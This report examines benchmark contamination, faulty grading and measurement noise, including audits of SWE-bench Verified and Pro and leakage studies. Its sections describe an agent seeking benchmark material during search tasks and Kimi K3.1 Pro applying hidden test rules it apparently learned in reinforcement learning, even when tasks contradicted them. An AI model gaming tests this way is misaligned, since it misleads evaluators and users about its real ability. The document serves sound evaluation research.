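GPQA-Main had the lowest leakage of the four benchmarks, but it shows the clearest sign of inflation. The model did far better on the leaked items, and its 50% on the items that weren't leaked is close to the 48% to 51% that the other three models scored on the whole test. This makes sense, because a memorised answer helps most when the model could not otherwise have found it, and a model that already gets 97% right on OpenBookQA has little to gain.

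This calculation assumes that the remaining items are clean, and they may not be. On HumanEval only six items are left, and ERNIE reproduced the full question text for some of those too. Its perfect score on them therefore doesn't show that leakage had no effect, and the zero in the table could be badly wrong. The two models with little detected leakage scored 76 and 89 on HumanEval, so much of ERNIE's score of 100 may come from memorization. If the undetected items had also leaked, the 86% on GSM8K would be inflated as well, and the true effect would be larger than 5 points. The estimate could also be too high, if short, easy questions are simpler to recite and the harder ones were left over.

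Applied to all 20 benchmarks, the calculation takes only about one point off ERNIE's average, leaving it at roughly 84 and still in first place. ERNIE also leads on the seven benchmarks where the probe found at most 0.4% leakage in any of the models (TriviaQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and SuperGPQA). On these, ERNIE averages 83.9, Hy3 82.0, MiMo 80.1 and DeepSeek 77.6. ERNIE's lead over the second-placed model shrinks from five points to two, and would disappear only if the probe missed a good deal of leakage on these tests as well. The study proves that ERNIE's training data contained test sets and gives good reason to ignore the model's scores on several benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

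Testers can measure the inflation directly in search agents by running the same tasks with the leaking pages blocked, which they can't do with answers a model has memorized. *Glasseek* (2026) did this with open agents that lead on benchmarks such as BrowseComp. One of them, Agents-A1, tried to reach benchmark-related material in 11.2% of its runs. Blocking the material cut its accuracy on those tasks from 91.6% to 46.5% and its overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%, so the inflation was 5.1 points. Marking the affected tasks wrong would have lowered the overall score by about 10 points, twice as much.

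Formulas that estimate inflation from the leakage rate can't replace measuring it directly. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raises MMLU scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject area. They multiplied accuracy by the share of questions they had found on the web and by a constant, 0.4. Two models with the same accuracy would get the same estimate even if only one had trained on the questions.

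### Checking models after post-training

Most people use post-trained models, which are harder to check for contamination. Post-training teaches a model to answer and then stop, so it seldom continues to further test items. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) and Tao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training can hide the signals that detectors rely on.

Contamination is particularly hard to detect in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. This makes such solutions more likely but does not train the model to predict the wording of the question. A tester who measures the model's loss on the question, or gives it half the question and asks for the rest, may therefore find no sign of contamination even if the model practised on that question many times. Tao and colleagues developed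 a detector specifically for contamination that enters during reinforcement learning.

Long reasoning can also cause the tester's software to misread a model's answers. In Reddy and Karmakar's study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a hidden option or blanked word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a distinct, "distributed" kind of memorisation, but more likely the software read part of the model's working as its answer. Long working would rarely match a hidden phrase exactly but would often contain half of its words. Misread answers would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original MMLU questions right, barely above guessing, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, got 68%.

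Testers can still look for knowledge that a model could not have got from the task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) questioned models about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before they had seen the code, and human experts compared the replies with hidden reference material. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed some evidence of a leak. For more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or details of the tests. The lower figure is the more convincing one, because a programmer who knows a public project can often guess which file a bug report concerns. (OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, partly because of training leakage.)

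A similar probe found hidden grading rules in a model's output. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks at the command line and grades them with tests that the agents can't see. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules found only in those tests and treated them as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still applied the original rule.

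Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and a language model as judge. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so on 1. They also wrote the start of each model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received. With this prompt, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on 6.

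In one task, the agent has to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. It may not have recalled them from the test, because a music student would know the conventional ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The judge may have counted other reasonable guesses as recall too. The comparison with K3 is better evidence, since a rule that anyone could guess should occur to both models. The edited task is the best evidence, because a model that had only guessed a rule should drop it once the instructions contradict it.

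*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. This suggests that K3.1 Pro learned the rules in post-training, possibly by practicing on tasks with the same or similar tests, where following an unstated rule would have earned a reward.

A drop on altered tasks is weaker evidence of a leak. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026 to test whether coding agents can cope when a familiar task changes. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, for example by demanding lower-case file names, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8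 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects involved, which limits contamination from leaked solutions. Qin and colleagues instead attribute the drops to overfitting, which would be benchmark-targeted training if developers tuned their models to tasks of this kind. The altered tasks might also be harder, and results from skilled programmers who had seen neither version would help show whether they are. Without such a baseline, the drop shows that the original score overstates how well these agents handle a modified task, but it doesn't establish the cause.

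### Experiments that control exposure

A researcher can measure the effect of a leak by creating one deliberately and comparing the same model with and without it. Singh's *LeakScale* does this with 2,048 invented programming tasks that a model can't solve without inside information.

A task of this type might ask for a program that keeps all orders above "the registered limit for key K-4417" and offer four limits: 50, 75, 100 and 150. Nothing in the task indicates which is right, so a model without the hidden fact should score 25%. A fixed program inserts the chosen value into the code and runs the code on hidden test data. Singh kept only tasks for which exactly one option passed every test.

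Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for each model. For each programming language, adapter A was trained on the hidden facts for half the tasks and adapter B on those for the other half. For every task, therefore, one adapter was trained on its answer and the other was not, and both had the same amount of training. This rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier, which was the main uncertainty in the calculations for ERNIE.

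Singh used two models, Mistral 7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B, and tasks in two programming languages. The models were heavily exposed to each hidden fact, which appeared 32 times in each of two formats.

| Model | Language | Without exposure | With exposure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
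| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

All four effects are statistically clear, but they are small compared with the 75 points the models could have gained by remembering every fact. Even after seeing an answer 64 times in training, the models often failed to give it in the test.

Rewording the tasks barely reduced the effect, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh changed the structure of the tasks, such as the names and layout of the data, exposure still added 2.8 to 5.6 points. A model can therefore keep its score on an altered version of a benchmark by carrying over leaked answers, and a tester may wrongly conclude that it had not memorised the original questions.

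Singh doesn't offer a correction for real benchmarks, and the numbers don't provide one. The effect was more than three times as large for Gemma as for Mistral in SQL, but smaller in Python. It also depends on the experimental setup, because Singh applied the adapters at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, and used a much higher randomness setting for Gemma in SQL than elsewhere. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the margins of error leave out variation between training runs. In a real benchmark, the model can usually work out some of the answers, so a leak can add less to its score.

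Researchers have also leaked whole test sets into training data in controlled experiments. According to Singh, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed that adding benchmarks to the training data can raise scores sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test and found that the effect depends on the number of copies, and also varies with the stage of training at which they appear and the way the model generates its answers. Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a text occurs more often in training.

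Together with the ERNIE figures, these results suggest that exposure to a test item matters little in two cases. A single copy in a vast training set may leave no usable memory, particularly in a small model, and even a strong memory adds nothing if the model would have solved the item anyway. The risk is greatest for difficult questions that have short answers and occur many times in the training data. GPQA questions are difficult and have short answers. A leakage rate doesn't measure how often items are repeated or whether the model could solve them without exposure, so two benchmarks with equal leakage can have very different inflation.

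### Auditing how far to trust a score

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a test of how far a score depends on memory. It needs neither training data nor new questions. They split the work between copies of one model. A "router" reads the question and passes on a version of it, and a "worker" answers from that version alone. In the clean condition, one router passes on everything. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete some of the information, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, and the worker gets all their versions together.

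They argue that on an uncontaminated benchmark, models should not score higher on the noisy versions than on the faithful one. If they consistently do, the scattered fragments may be prompting them to remember the original question. Of the 12 models tested on 100 multiple-choice questions, 5 beat their clean score with one noisy router, 10 with eight, and 8 with nine. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score in all nine settings, DeepSeek-Chat in only one. The largest gain was 26 points.

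A simpler explanation for much of this is that the worker sees up to nine versions of the question in the noisy condition but only one in the clean condition. Different routers delete different things, so the worker can piece the question together, and some of the rewritings may make it easier to understand. The fair comparison is between one faithful router and one noisy router, and there the noise did harm. Across all the models, 150 answers changed from right to wrong and 112 from wrong to right. The balance shifted only with more routers, reaching 180 improvements and 116 losses with nine. Song and colleagues recognise that routers can complement one another but assume that the effect is small. With only 100 questions, gains of a few points for a single model could also be due to chance.

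Running the same procedure on questions written after the models' release would distinguish between the two explanations. If the gains persisted, memory could not be the cause, because no model could have seen the questions. Until someone does this, the audit can't show that one model's score is more contaminated than another's.

Song and colleagues' practical conclusion doesn't depend on the router experiment. They would keep benchmarks, since answering questions correctly in a fixed format is a useful ability in itself, but they want each score to come with a second judgement about how credible it is as evidence of general ability. A buyer might then prefer a model with a slightly lower score that owes less to familiarity with the test. Qin and colleagues similarly ask developers to publish decontamination reports and adjusted scores alongside the originals. For the adjusted score, separate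 accuracy figures for the leaked items and the rest would be more informative than the Anti-Hack total, because readers could see how much of the test had leaked and whether the model did any better on that part.

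## What did audits of the standard coding benchmark find?

Leaked answers and faulty grading affected scores on SWE-bench Verified, the usual measure of progress in AI coding from 2024 to early 2026. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

### How a SWE-bench task works

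The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers had already solved in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. A programmer resolved the issue by submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code) with tests of the change. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests or the programmer's solution.

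The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the patch has fixed the issue. The second group, called regression tests, already passed on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a correct patch gets no credit if it fails one unfair test.

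Unfair tests are common because the original programmers wrote them to check one particular solution, not every reasonable one. OpenAI tried to remove the affected tasks by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether faulty tasks were the cause. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

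The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict and required details of the original solution that a correct patch did not need. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for behaviour that was never requested in the issue. The other seven had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI judged that these flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

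The task pylint-4551 shows how a strict test works. Pylint checks Python code, and its component pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the labels programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. If a type hint marks `a` as a string, the user wants the diagram to show that.

The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports but the issue doesn't mention. If a model fixes the diagrams correctly but calls its function `read_type_hint`, or puts the code somewhere else, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file. The model then gets no credit for its correct fix.

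In sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three problems with one mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the known flaws affect 16.4% of the benchmark. The unaudited tasks may also have flaws, but if o3 reliably passed a task, its tests can't have been impossible to satisfy.

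### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, tests and original fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. GPT-5 could adapt its approach to the replies. A judge model graded how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strongest cases it published.

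All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for a task from Django, a web framework, after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in another fix and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames, from only the task's identifier.

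These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks they could recall. The models may have learned the fixes from the public projects rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Either way, a model could use what it remembered to pass the tests.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites research in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of an issue alone. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on unseen projects. But when Liu and colleagues checked whether leading agents did better on older tasks, which have had more time to spread online, they found no detectable effect. This check is limited because a task's age is only a rough guide to how often it appears in training data.

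Contamination and flawed tests can make each other's effects worse. One Django task has a test that requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model trained on the release notes could therefore pass a task that a programmer with no knowledge of the later version would probably fail. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

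### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If 82 of the 500 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Models soon scored higher. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model, gives its score as 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, gives 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

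The table shows how many of the 82 flawed tasks each model must have passed even if it solved all of the other 418.

| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Minimum number of flawed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 (30%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 (70%) |

So 83.6% was never a real ceiling, and a commenter in *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's post, drew the same conclusion from the published scores. This doesn't show that the tests were fair, because a test that requires a name the task doesn't state is unfair even if some models supply the name.

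Some models may simply guess the unstated name. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and a model could guess it by studying how the project names its functions. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions on SWE-Milestone, a different coding benchmark. Parts of a project whose tests depended on an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable parts without this problem failed in 48.4%. Agents still passed about a fifth of the time, but they needed the right name to pass. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

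If a model solved all 418 other tasks on SWE-bench Verified and passed the 82 flawed ones at the rate Ding found, it would score about 87%. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 scored much higher. They are probably better at guessing than the agents in Ding's data, and many of OpenAI's 82 tasks may be easier to pass than the ones Ding examined. The models may also have remembered the answers.

To test the memory explanation, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each patch was to have come from memory, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments. According to *Section 6*, notes on the capabilities chapter of the Mythos Preview system card, pass rates stayed stable however strictly suspect patches were filtered out, and Mythos Preview kept its lead throughout. This is good evidence that the model was not copying whole solutions. It is weaker evidence about the flawed tasks,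 where remembering one word could be enough to pass. A patch that contains `edit_only` but is otherwise original would look much like a skilled programmer's work.

OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too severe in calling tasks nearly impossible. Liu and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring entries on the public leaderboard, all from 2025 or earlier. The best entry solved 396 tasks, fewer than the 418 without flaws, but together the ten solved 449. Agents of that period could therefore pass at least 31 of the 82 flawed tasks. The annotators who helped build the benchmark had tended to rate the 51 tasks that none of the ten solved as more time-consuming than the rest, so difficulty explains some of those failures.

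The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. An increase from 84% to 94% could come from better programming, better guesses about what the tests check, or better recall, and a buyer wants to know only about the first.

### The replacement and its faults

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than Verified. When OpenAI ran its contamination probe on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But Pro's tasks and tests also came from the history of real code projects, so it could have the same grading errors as Verified.

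The pass rate of leading models on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of these tasks, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a second review, five software engineers examined each task.

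The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

The score of 80.3% was again higher than it could have been if every broken task had been impossible. But the engineers named weak tests, which are too easy to pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The flaws in the other 180 or so broken tasks should make them harder. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 75%. A model scoring 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of the 180.

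The difference between a model's scores on Verified and Pro isn't a sound measure of "benchmark inflation", because Pro was designed to be harder and has its own broken tasks. *Vibe Coding* nevertheless treats this difference as the scale of inflation. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, but the 15-point difference could reflect any mixture of contamination, difficulty and bad tests.

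### Tests that accept wrong code

Strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while weak tests make it look better. For example, a weak test for the Pylint task might check only that pyreverse runs without crashing, so it would pass a patch that leaves the type hints out of the diagram.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding weak tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 had often failed, and weak tests are most likely among the tasks that models pass. *Vibe Coding* describes a separate audit of the top 30 SWE-bench agents, in which about one in five "solved" patches passed the tests but was wrong.

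Other researchers have found fewer weak tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of Verified's tasks. That is 26 tasks, too few to account for a fifth of a leading agent's passing patches. The two audits must have used different standards or different versions of SWE-bench.

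Weak tests accept wrong patches and overly strict tests reject correct ones. These errors partly cancel out, which makes a score hard to correct. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks. If one in five of those patches is wrong, 64 are real solutions. If the tests also rejected 10 correct patches, the model solved 74 tasks. Correcting only for strict tests would raise the score to 90, and correcting only for weak tests would lower it to 64.

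Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also audited Pro. According to the website Noqta, Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch did what the task asked. Pro's grade disagreed with the language model's judgment on roughly a third of 789 attempts. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but OpenAI's larger audit also found problems on this scale.

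Even a correct patch may not be good enough to use, because a project's maintainers also have to maintain the code afterwards. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had maintainers review patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, written by agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR concluded that they would have refused to merge about half of the patches. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result does not show that they couldn't produce acceptable code. It does show that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided.

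### The reply from SWE-bench's makers

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, responded to OpenAI's first audit in the Hacker News discussion. He agreed that Verified was saturated at 93.9% but said that developers whose models scored lower still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually saturate, and pointed to newer tests from his team and to versions of SWE-bench that were not yet saturated.

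A model that scores below 93.9% could raise its score without becoming more useful. For example, a developer could close part of the gap by training the model to guess hidden names.

Press (2026) also rejects the argument that SWE-bench is invalid because its data are public. He points out that models score close to 0% when such a benchmark is new, which they would not do if they had memorised the answers. Consistent with this, the weakest entry on the Verified leaderboard solved only 2 of the 500 tasks. This is a good argument against the idea that public code alone gives the answers away. It applies less to later models, which developers trained after the benchmark had become famous and its solutions had spread. OpenAI's probe found that three of those models could recall parts of the solutions.

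### Publishing an audit trail with each score

Ganhotra argued in November 2026 for a general rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. Any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest should have a separate score.

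Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of both audits without saying which tasks were flawed. With those labels, anyone could compare a model's pass rate on the 82 flawed tasks in Verified with its pass rate on the others. A model that did almost equally well on both would deserve suspicion, particularly if it supplied names that nobody could infer from the issue or the code.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for the previous model, but did not describe how it had built or checked the test, so outsiders cannot assess the improvement. In the same announcement, OpenAI said in a footnote to its Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra objects that companies know enough to add such warnings but still publish the scores.

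A description of the review process would not be enough by itself. A 2024 audit trail for Verified would have correctly shown that three experts had checked every task, but at least 82 flawed tasks still got through. Reviewers may need to see how models fail, because a hidden requirement is easy to overlook until a correct patch fails because of it. Across eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that AI auditors that read records of agents' attempts as well as a task's materials flagged 8.5% more tasks as having major problems than auditors that read only the materials.

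Their study also suggests that audits are now cheap enough to become routine. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. It flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without looking up OpenAI's post. The rate was 14.1% in coding, lower than in most fields, and above 40% in medicine and AI safety. People still have to check the results, because reviewers fully agreed with only 73% of the 56 major problems they examined.

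Wang and colleagues found that average scores on Verified rose by 9.9% when they left out the tasks their auditor had flagged. The increase alone doesn't show that the separate score for cleaner tasks is more accurate, because removing any set of tasks that models tend to fail would raise the average.

Publishing the hidden requirements would help any model that trained on the list of names each test expects. Benchmark makers could avoid this by adding the missing details to the task descriptions, so that every model gets them. Ding has released such additions for the benchmarks in that study. Developers would then have to retest older models, because scores on the corrected tasks would not be comparable with those already published.

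## Why does the same model get different scores from different testers?

DeepSeek reported that its model R1-0528 solved 57.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the same model solved 33% with Epoch AI's tools. DeepSeek had run the model in a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch AI used tools from another scaffold, SWE-agent, and some models often failed to operate those tools. Flawed tasks can't explain the gap, since both testers used the same benchmark.

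Both scores may be correct, because the model had different tools in each test. Other differences between testers' scores come from errors, such as a harness stopping the model before it has answered, or from chance. Testers should fix the errors and average out chance with more runs. Two correct results from different set-ups can both be reported, provided each tester describes the set-up.

### Prompts and answer extraction

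Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in an MMLU prompt, trying 30 options such as a comma, "#" and "|". Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 points for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of character could put any of the models compared in first place. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@".

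These ranges depend on the worst of 30 characters, and few testers would separate examples with question marks. But GPT-4o's standard deviation across the characters was 8.8 points, more than enough to reorder a leaderboard.

Sometimes the model gives the right answer in a form that the grader doesn't recognise. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues worded the instructions in 12 ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the harness compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A model grader isn't always necessary, since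 a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent formulas was about as steady on mathematics problems.

Su and colleagues found that good separators direct the model's attention to the important parts of the prompt, which would change the answer itself. Hua and colleagues did not vary the separators, so their result doesn't fully explain this finding.

Errors in extracting a model's answer can greatly change its score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The testing software for one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped every model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software recorded no answer. Its score rose by 85.9 points when they let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer.

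Changing the rule for extracting answers rarely changes a model's score by much. In the audit, it changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. Even so, when Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

Ordinary differences in wording often matter much less. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt.

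### Budgets, hardware and hosting

A harness limits how many tokens a model may produce. If the limit is too low, the harness cuts a reasoning model off before it finishes, and the score drops. Berriche and colleagues traced a gap of 81 points to this setting.

Agents also need memory and processor time, which makes it harder to distinguish an error from a change in the test. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, and infrastructure faults ended 5.8% of attempts.

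Allowing three times the recommended resources cut the faults to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut the faults by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, for a total gain of 6 points over the strictest level. Agents could now use methods that had been impossible under the limits. In one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of standard data tools, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Extra resources therefore mostly reduced faults up to about three times the recommended level, but beyond that they changed what the test measured.

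Testers who reach a model through a hosting company depend on that company's settings too. Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA Diamond through several hosts, and some returned empty or shortened answers or refused requests. One host failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting to OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts made more mistakes with new models, which testers most want to compare.

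A hosted model can also change while keeping the same name. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that unannounced updates make identical tests give different results at different times. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect because they can't run the old version. The best available precaution is to record the exact version and date of every run, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does.

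Testers also revise their own software. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI retested key models and left the older results out of its main graph. A reader who compared a January score with a March score could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

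### Chance and repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up.

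Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers process requests in parallel can still change which token has the highest probability. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and after that the agent might try a different solution. Zero temperature can also make a model perform worse. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

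The number of attempts changes what a score measures. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, pass@5 the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5 the chance that all five do. In another scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is therefore a mistake. Someone who can easily check solutions may care most about pass@5, but pass^5 is the score needed for deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised.

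### How large a gap has to be

For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Now suppose that model A scores 83% and model B scores 80% on the same 500 items. If a tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so a gap of 3 points is unremarkable. But the models took the same test, and the items that both solved or both failed say nothing about which is better. Suppose that A alone solved 40 items and B alone solved 25. The gap is (40 − 25)/500, or 3.0 points, and its standard error is

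SE = √{[(40 + 25)/500 − (15/500)²]/500} ≈ 1.6 points

The gap is now 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.2, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The tester gets this precision without running anything new, but needs the results for each item, not just the two totals. This is also why two models can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap.

Averaging several runs helps further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first. In most of the tests that Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so the gain can be considerable. For HumanEval, with 164 items and models near 50%, Wang estimates the gap needed for significance at the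 5% level:

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Readers who have only the published totals can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For scores near 80% on 500 items, a gap must exceed about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. Anthropic similarly advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points, based on its hardware experiments, unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

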